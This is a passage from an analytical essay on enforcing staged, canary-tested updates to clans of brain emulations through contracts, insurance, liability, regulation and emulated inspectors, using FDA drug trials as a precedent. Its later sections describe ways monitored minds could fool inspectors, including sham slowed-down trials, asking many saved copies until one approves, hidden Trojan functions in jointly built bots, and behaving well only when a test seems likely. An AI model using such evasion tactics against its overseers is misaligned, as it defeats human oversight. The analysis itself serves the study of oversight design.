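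Industry bodies have had mixed success in holding their members to a standard. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants in the United States, with Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemical industry. Experts generally consider the institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

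### What buyers could demand

A business that hires copies could write staged exposure into the contract. The contract might bar any copy updated in the past 30 days, or require a refund if the operator had skipped a trial. If buyers set different minimum ages for updates, the updates would reach them in stages. An operator could also offer a discount to customers who accepted updates immediately, and watch how those copies performed before updating the others. But if every buyer insisted on a month of experience elsewhere, no copies would gain that experience, as Beattie and colleagues noted about patches.

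Most buyers could not tell from a copy's behaviour whether its operator had run a trial. Askell and colleagues compare AI customers to people who cannot judge the safety of an aircraft's software. To check, a buyer would need to see the operator's records, and the operator might fear that sharing them would reveal trade secrets.

Emulations could let a buyer check a trial without exposing the operator's secrets. Hanson imagines a "safe", a sealed space that can release only a single yes or no. The buyer and the operator each send in a temporary copy. The operator's copy shows the trial records to the buyer's copy, which answers whether the trial met the contract. This doesn't guarantee that the records are genuine. An operator could also bring in the records of an honest trial and secretly run a different version elsewhere.

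Loose checking could do more harm than good over time. Hanson's chapter *Rules* argues that when enforcement is weak, a more competitive economy selects for people who cheat to appear successful as well as for those who succeed honestly. If half the clans that signed such contracts secretly skipped their trials, they could charge the price of carefully tested workers without paying for the tests, and might eventually displace the honest clans.

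Even perfect checking protects only the people whom the buyer cares about. A factory owner would want workers who did not wreck the machines, but might not pay for a trial long enough to reveal that the workers polluted a river. A clan could share the buyer's risk by investing in the firm that hired its members, which Hanson expects many clans to do. This would give the clan more reason to prevent the firm's losses, but not to prevent pollution that the firm does not pay for.

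### Insurance

An insurer has a reason to inspect trials, because it may have to pay for the damage if an operator skips one. It could charge lower premiums to operators that stage their updates, and refuse to pay if an operator lied about it. If the insurer can't observe the trials, insurance makes the problem worse, because an operator that pays the same premium either way has no financial reason to wait.

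Separate insurers might not offer a large enough discount when clans can harm each other. In the airline example, an insurer that covers one airline and expects the other not to screen saves only 180 when its client screens, so it would not reduce the premium by the 185 that screening costs. Kunreuther and Heal point out that one insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and reduce each premium by 200.

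A single insurer would have a different weakness, which is that its clients could all cause losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 clans, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a large loss this year, and keeps enough money to pay 20 claims. If the risks are independent, it should expect about five claims and would almost never run out of money. If all the clans use the same update, there is a 0.5 percent chance that 1,000 claims arrive together, and the insurer could then pay only two cents of every dollar it owes. To prevent this, it would have to limit how many clients took the same update at once.

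*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group may gain from keeping long-term risks high, because fewer people buy insurance when life is safe. Each insurer would still want its own clients to have fewer accidents once it had set their premiums. But insurers might not campaign for measures that made bad updates rare across the economy.

Insurance can also make it harder for customers to recognise careful operators. Baharad (2024) argues in *Reliability Insurance* that patients have more reason to trust a doctor who would personally suffer for giving bad treatment, and that liability insurance weakens this signal. A clan might therefore win more trust by leaving part of its risk uninsured, but customers would have to know how much was uninsured and whether the clan could afford to pay.

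### Strict liability

Strict liability does not require anyone to monitor the trials. If an operator pays for all the harm its updates cause, b rises to 1, and the longest worthwhile wait in the example returns to 7.6 days. Courts would not have to decide whether a 30-day trial was long enough, because the operator would owe the same compensation whatever the trial's length. The rule would also solve the airline problem, because an airline that had to pay for damage to the other airline's planes would face expected losses of up to 300 if it did not screen, and so would pay 185 to screen.

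Victims would still have to notice the harm and trace it to an update. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months to work out which bag had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and where that bag had come from. The cause might be quicker to find with emulations, since a court could restore a copy saved before the update and test it against a later one. But if victims could prove their case only one time in ten, b would fall to 10 percent again, and the worthwhile wait would return to about 18 hours.

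An operator's wealth also limits what liability can recover. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may give too little attention to catastrophes that would cost more than they could pay. After a year, a clan that spends $98 of every $100 it earns on hardware and saves the rest has savings equal to 7.3 days of output, which is the most it can lose in court. If all the harm from a bad update falls on other people, the clan's longest worthwhile wait is 1.8 days, whether the damage amounts to a month of its output or a century. If it could be made to pay in full for damage worth a year of its output, that wait would be 92 days.

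Heavier penalties would not change this, since the clan has nothing more to give. Threats against individual members might not work either. Bostrom and Shulman expect that groups whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves could ignore personal punishment. They suggest directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its minds. A clan that wanted above all to run more copies would fear losing its hardware more than the deletion of the copy that had approved the update.

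Customers or trading partners could instead ask the clan to deposit money before releasing an update, and return it if no harm appeared. This would also restrain new entrants, because an operator with no reputation would still have a deposit to lose. But the deposit would have to be large enough to cover a disaster, and the clans with the thinnest margins, which have the strongest reason to hurry, would be least able to raise it.

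## Whether regulation could enforce staged exposure

Liability and deposits make an operator pay only after a bad update does damage, and a clan with thin margins may be unable to pay. A government could act earlier by forbidding operators to update every copy without a trial. Because the rule would bind every operator, none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the trial. But inspectors would need to tell real trials from sham ones.

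### What a rule could require

The simplest rule would bar an operator from updating its remaining copies until the canaries had run the update for a minimum period of, say, 30 days. An inspector would have to confirm when the canaries received the update, that no other copies received it before the period ended, and that the operator then released the same version it had tested. Good records could establish all of this. The inspector would find it much harder to confirm that anyone was monitoring the canaries, or that their work was demanding enough to reveal a fault.

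An operator could also exploit how the rule measures time. On Hanson's estimate, slowing an emulation down makes it proportionally cheaper to run. If the rule required 30 calendar days, an operator could run canaries at one thousandth of human speed, so that they experienced only 43 minutes. The trial would comply with the rule and cost little, but it would be worthless. If the rule counted subjective time instead, canaries running at a million times human speed could complete a subjective year in 32 seconds, before any customer had replied to them. A sensible rule would set minimums for both calendar and subjective time, and would require the canaries to do the same work at the same speed as the copies due to receive the update.

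A government could instead cap the share of copies that an operator may update in a given period, for example at 10 percent a week. This limits the size of a failure without requiring anyone to judge the quality of a trial. In the million-copy clan example, the flaw appeared on the tenth day. Under this cap, 20 percent of the clan would have had the update by then, and about 80,000 copies would have broken down instead of 400,000. That is still far more than the 400 who broke down in the canary trial, so a cap works best alongside an observation period.

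To enforce a cap, an inspector must know how many copies a clan has and which version each one runs. An operator with a million working copies could start nine million more at a thousandth of human speed, for the price of 9,000 ordinary workers. The entire workforce could then be just 10 percent of the clan's ten million members. Weighting copies by speed would prevent this, but Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting would need intrusive monitoring, and a speed-weighted cap would need it too. The cap must also cover new copies made from an updated template. Otherwise an operator that relies on copies that last only a day could replace its whole workforce overnight without updating any existing copy.

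Under an approval rule, the operator would need permission before wide release from a regulator, which would have to check that the trial records were genuine and complete. If a harmful update has an even chance of looking safe in any one trial, an operator that secretly runs five trials has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one clean result to submit. The regulator could require operators to register every trial before it starts and to account for every canary, including any they deleted. Someone would still have to decide whether a slight change in the canaries' mood was a harm, a side effect or an improvement.

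All of these rules must define an update, which is awkward for emulations because every day at work changes a copy a little. A law that covered all training would require a trial before an operator could hold a seminar, but if it covered only software changes, an operator could try to produce the same effect by training. A workable definition might cover any change that many copies receive from a common source, since that is how one flaw reaches them all.

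A fee might do better than a prohibition. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that politicians under pressure to act should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them. A government could similarly charge operators for every copy they update before the trial is over. In the earlier example, skipping a 30-day trial of a 2 percent improvement gains the operator 0.6 days of output per copy. A fee slightly above the value of that output would make waiting cheaper, while an operator with a dangerous security hole could pay and release its patch at once. But the fee would not deter an operator whose update raised output by 20 percent, and a change that large probably needs a trial more than most.

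### The regulator's clock

Human officials would seem very slow to fast minds. A 30-day review would last 82 subjective years for a kilo-em. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide most applications to sell new medicines within ten months, which would be more than 800 subjective years. If Hanson is right that the economy would double every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. He also expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so the copies who applied for permission would have retired long before the decision.

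Whatever its speed, a clan would still lose only about 14 hours of output by waiting for the review of a 2 percent improvement. But other updates would pile up during the review. If a clan of kilo-ems produced one every subjective week, about 4,300 would be waiting by the time the regulator ruled on the first. Even at one update per clock day, 30 would be waiting, many of them built on earlier ones. If the regulator rejected an early change, the clan might have to abandon later work that depended on it. The clan would also be tempted to use the unapproved changes secretly.

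Humans could more realistically write the rules in advance and leave individual decisions to emulated reviewers. A kilo-em reviewer could study one application for a subjective month in 43 minutes of clock time. Humans would supervise the reviewers only loosely, since even with weekly meetings the reviewers would go 19 subjective years between them.

Regulators would also have to let some security patches through at once, and operators could then call ordinary updates urgent. CrowdStrike's fast channel, for instance, carried routine files as well as urgent ones. A regulator could limit each operator to a few emergency releases a year and require a full trial afterwards, but operators might not run the trials. Drug companies often fail to carry out studies they promise to do later.

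### Drug trials as a precedent

Drug regulation is the closest real case of compulsory staged exposure. In the United States, a company usually gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers first, to find a tolerable dose and check for immediate harm. It then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients, then on hundreds or thousands, often comparing them with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The trials generally take years, and the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA has examined the results and approved it.

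Drug companies compete hard, but they cannot win customers by skipping trials because they cannot sell unapproved drugs. This is strong evidence that a law can maintain a trial period despite competition. However, patents make the wait easier to afford by keeping cheap copies of a drug off the market for some years after approval. A clan that spends almost everything it earns on hardware might not survive a wait that a drug company can finance.

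The FDA examines full reports of drug companies' own studies, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. It does not test the drugs itself. An emulation regulator could work the same way and would not need canaries of its own, but it would depend on records the operator had produced.

Even long trials miss some harms, and canary trials would too. According to *How safe are new drugs*, companies or regulators withdrew 4.2 percent of the new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. The paper also cites a US figure of 2.9 percent (16 of 548 drugs). Some harms emerge much later. In 2016 the FDA warned that the side effects of fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that doctors had prescribed for decades, generally outweighed the benefits for patients with certain common infections.

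The law shifted some of the pressure to hurry onto the regulator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has promised quick decisions in return. In 2008, its target was to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

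*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared the dates of FDA approvals with what later happened to the drugs. Decisions clustered just before deadlines, and drugs that the agency approved then had more safety problems once on sale. A reviewer who gets credit for meeting a deadline has a reason to approve a doubtful application just before it rather than ask for another month of study. The Harvard Gazette reports that a model of such decisions predicts this pattern.

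FDA officials have disputed this link since Carpenter and other colleagues first reported it in 2008. The agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. One official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual comparison group. The researchers revised their analysis and still found a link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then criticised the 2012 paper for data errors and for leaving out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. A drug with a complicated safety record, for instance, might take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, with or without a deadline. Nardinelli was an FDA economist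 defending his own agency, but the objection is reasonable.

Deadlines could also be worth having even if they do some harm. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to weigh speed against safety, because there was no agreed method for judging the agency's record. Philipson and Sun estimate that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion, while the loss of drug safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even with the smallest gain and the largest cost, society would have come out $1.4 billion ahead.

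These estimates do not support skipping trials, because the fee laws shortened officials' review and companies still had to test their drugs on patients first. The figures suggest that a regulator of emulations should set aside enough time for the trial and then decide quickly. Carpenter did not want to abolish deadlines, but he thought other arrangements might balance speed and care better.

Regulators can also give in to pressure by approving first and asking for more evidence afterwards. A 2017 medical commentary, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), looked at studies the FDA had asked companies to do after approval. After five to six years, companies had completed 54 percent of them and had not started 20 percent. The rest were late or still running. The FDA rarely punished the delays. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a search of FDA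 warning letters since 2012 found only one about such a study. The agency said it normally gives companies a chance to correct the problem voluntarily before it acts.

An operator would have even less reason to finish a trial after releasing an update to every copy, because it would have no unexposed copies left to protect and bad results could only cost it money. If a regulator allows emergency releases, it should probably make the permission expire, and the copies return to the old version, unless the operator completes the trial. Unlike a drug that a patient has swallowed, an update could be undone if the regulator required archives from before it.

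### Inspectors made from copies

To confirm that a clan had held back an update, inspectors would have to look inside the computers where its members lived. Those computers would also hold trade secrets and private thoughts. Several proposals try to give inspectors access without letting them take any data away.

Shulman imagines two governments that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of a mind it trusts to a joint monitoring team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them see the same feeds. Any member can raise an alarm on its own, but messages must be public and too short to hide codes. The governments regularly restore the monitors to a saved state, so the monitors forget what they saw and cannot use it to attack the country that admitted them. Rival clans could monitor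 each other's trials in the same way.

Bostrom and Shulman describe a simpler arrangement, in which one digital inspector has full access to a computer, reports whether anything criminal is happening and then discards its memories. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. Hanson suggests a similar job for police spurs, which would study private information and report only violations of the law.

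The law could also require the treaty bots and the vetoes by saved copies that Bostrom and Shulman propose. The regulator and the clans would build each bot together.

These inspectors would not find undeclared computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including privately owned computers, but they expect cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Inspectors could also look for physical traces. Hanson thinks emulations would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so a large hidden clan would use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. It would also need customers, and some of them might wonder where the workers they hired came from.

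A staging rule can still work if some hardware is hidden. If 1 percent of all copies escape the rule and share a fatal flaw, the economy loses 1 percent of its workers. Hidden hardware is a bigger problem for a limit on copying, because secret copies can keep multiplying. But even under a staging rule, a few hidden copies would be dangerous if they could harm everyone else, as they might if an untested update made them skilled and hostile.

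Bribing a joint team would be hard, because any honest member can raise the alarm. If five members each have an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. The members would need to come from different clans, because five copies of one mind would probably all take the same bribe. Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they cannot tell from reality, so an inspector offered a bribe might suspect a test and refuse. But the inspected clan could also suspect a test, and behave well only while an inspection seemed likely.

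Publishing the code of an emulated inspector is risky because any operator with a copy could rehearse in private until it found a lie that the inspector believed. The clan could use the code to confirm that the right inspector had arrived, but not to predict what it would overlook. A regulator could reduce the risk by drawing inspectors at random from a large pool or by keeping their exact saved states secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

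Jointly built treaty bots have a similar weakness. Bostrom and Shulman warn that joint construction fails if one side can insert a "Trojan horse", a hidden function that the other cannot detect. The bot might then let only one clan update early. Saved copies would be easier to manipulate, because the operator could brief many of them slightly differently and report only the favourable answer. If each copy approved a bad update 10 percent of the time, an operator that asked 30 would get at least one approval about 96 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore hold the archives itself and choose which copy to ask.

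Inspectors may also share the flaw they are looking for. If an update makes minds slightly too trusting, a reviewer who has taken it will see nothing wrong with canaries that are too trusting. Restoring reviewers from a state saved before the update solves this for flaws the update introduced but not for older ones, which is another reason to mix clans. The saved state also can't be too old. For kilo-ems, an archive from last month is a lifetime out of date, and a reviewer restored from it might reject a good update just because it was unfamiliar.

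Inspectors who remember no earlier visit would miss a gradual change of loyalty, which shows up only when someone compares this month's minds with last month's. Each visit could look normal while the clan drifted a long way. The inspectors could leave sealed measurements for their successors, but any of these might leak.

All reviewers would eventually need updates too. A regulator could require that they receive each update last, so that a flaw they missed would not already have damaged them.

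### Countries without the rule

Even good inspectors would have no power in a country that refused to admit them. Shulman argues that national rules on emulations could badly disadvantage the countries that adopted them. If output doubles in weeks, a country that puts self-sacrificing emulations to work could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might abandon their rules to avoid that, or the leading country might spread its values, by force if necessary. Hanson similarly wrote in 1994 that, without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads despite bans elsewhere. He thought delay would also make the change more sudden, because supporting technologies would have more time to mature.

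They were writing about rules that would keep a country from using certain workers at all, whereas a staging rule only delays its use of each improvement. Suppose an unregulated rival doubles its output every 30 days, with a tenth of that growth coming from updates and the rest from new hardware and copies. The table shows how far a regulated country's output would fall below its rival's.

| Rule | After 30 days | After a year | After a year if lower productivity also slows growth |
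|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copying that stops nearly all growth | 50 percent | 99.98 percent | 99.98 percent |
| 30-day hold on every update | 7 percent | 7 percent | 47 percent |
| Trial of one subjective year for kilo-ems | 0.08 percent | 0.08 percent | 0.8 percent |

In the last column, a country with less output also has less to spend on new computers, so its growth rate falls in proportion and the gap widens. A 30-day hold would then leave the rival almost twice as large within a year, which could make a government abandon the rule. The loss from the kilo-em trial stays below 1 percent. The numbers are invented, and the hold would cause a larger loss if updates provided more of the growth. But they suggest that Shulman's objection is strong against bans and human-speed reviews and weak against short trials of fast minds.

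The rule could also help a country keep up. If a correlated failure stopped all growth for ten days, the country's economy would end up 21 percent smaller than it would have been otherwise. The short trial would be worth the loss shown in the last column if it eliminated even a 4 percent yearly chance of such a failure. But a trial that short would miss faults that take weeks of clock time to appear.

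An operator that disliked the rule could move abroad in minutes, since its copies could travel as data, but the copies' customers and colleagues could not all follow. Kilo-ems must stay close together to meet comfortably, and Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few large cities. A city could therefore demand proof of a trial from any copy that worked there, wherever its operator was based. The FDA similarly requires approval for drugs sold in the United States, including those made abroad.

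This would be less effective against clans that already had members everywhere. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an organisation spread over many countries may be able to withstand action by any one of them. Such a clan could release every update first in the country with the weakest rules, where workers would be the first exposed to any defects. Countries with stricter rules would benefit from the evidence. American regulators had not approved thalidomide when doctors in other countries discovered that it caused severe birth defects, and most American families were spared.

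### When the enforcer becomes the danger

Global enforcement would leave no country outside the rules, and Shulman thinks emulations could make it possible. A government could fill its police force and bureaucracy with copies of one saved mind, enough to provide a monitor for every resident. Joint teams could extend this system across borders until the world had a single decision-making authority, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". It could control experiments on emulations and protect a liberal constitution. Shulman warns that the same tools could produce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

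A despotic government policed by copies could last because of the same features that make copies good inspectors. Human police grow old, change their minds and sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Officers who return to a saved state after every short shift would never come to doubt their orders. Bostrom and Shulman add that better coordination could make despots harder to overthrow, which would give them less need to consider what others wanted. Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, since leaders could run faster than their subjects and put their own short-lived copies in positions of trust.

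A staging rule would give its enforcer control over an update channel that can change millions of minds. An enforcer that can hold back updates might also find a way to send its own, starting with one that makes everyone more obedient. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by building a system that can only delay updates. Each hold would expire on a fixed date unless several independent bodies renewed it, and nobody at the regulator could modify a copy. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want several groups to share control of any automated security force, and advise against many permanent choices early on, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

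How much surveillance a regulator needs depends on how much evasion it will accept. For declared copies, it mostly needs dates, version numbers, head counts and trial records, but finding every hidden copy would mean watching every computer. Hanson thinks global limits on copying would need strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. A staging rule can usually work despite a little cheating, so a government could do without much of that surveillance. A regulator that insisted on perfect compliance would have to build the apparatus Shulman fears just to enforce a delay of a few hours or days.

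A single world regulator could also undermine staged exposure by approving an update for every clan at once. If its reviewers had missed a flaw, the whole economy could fail together. To prevent this, it would need to stagger its approvals or limit how quickly each update spread. Separate national regulators would stagger approvals without planning to. Their decisions would be inconsistent and some would take longer than necessary, but when the first copies broke down, other countries would probably still be running the old version.
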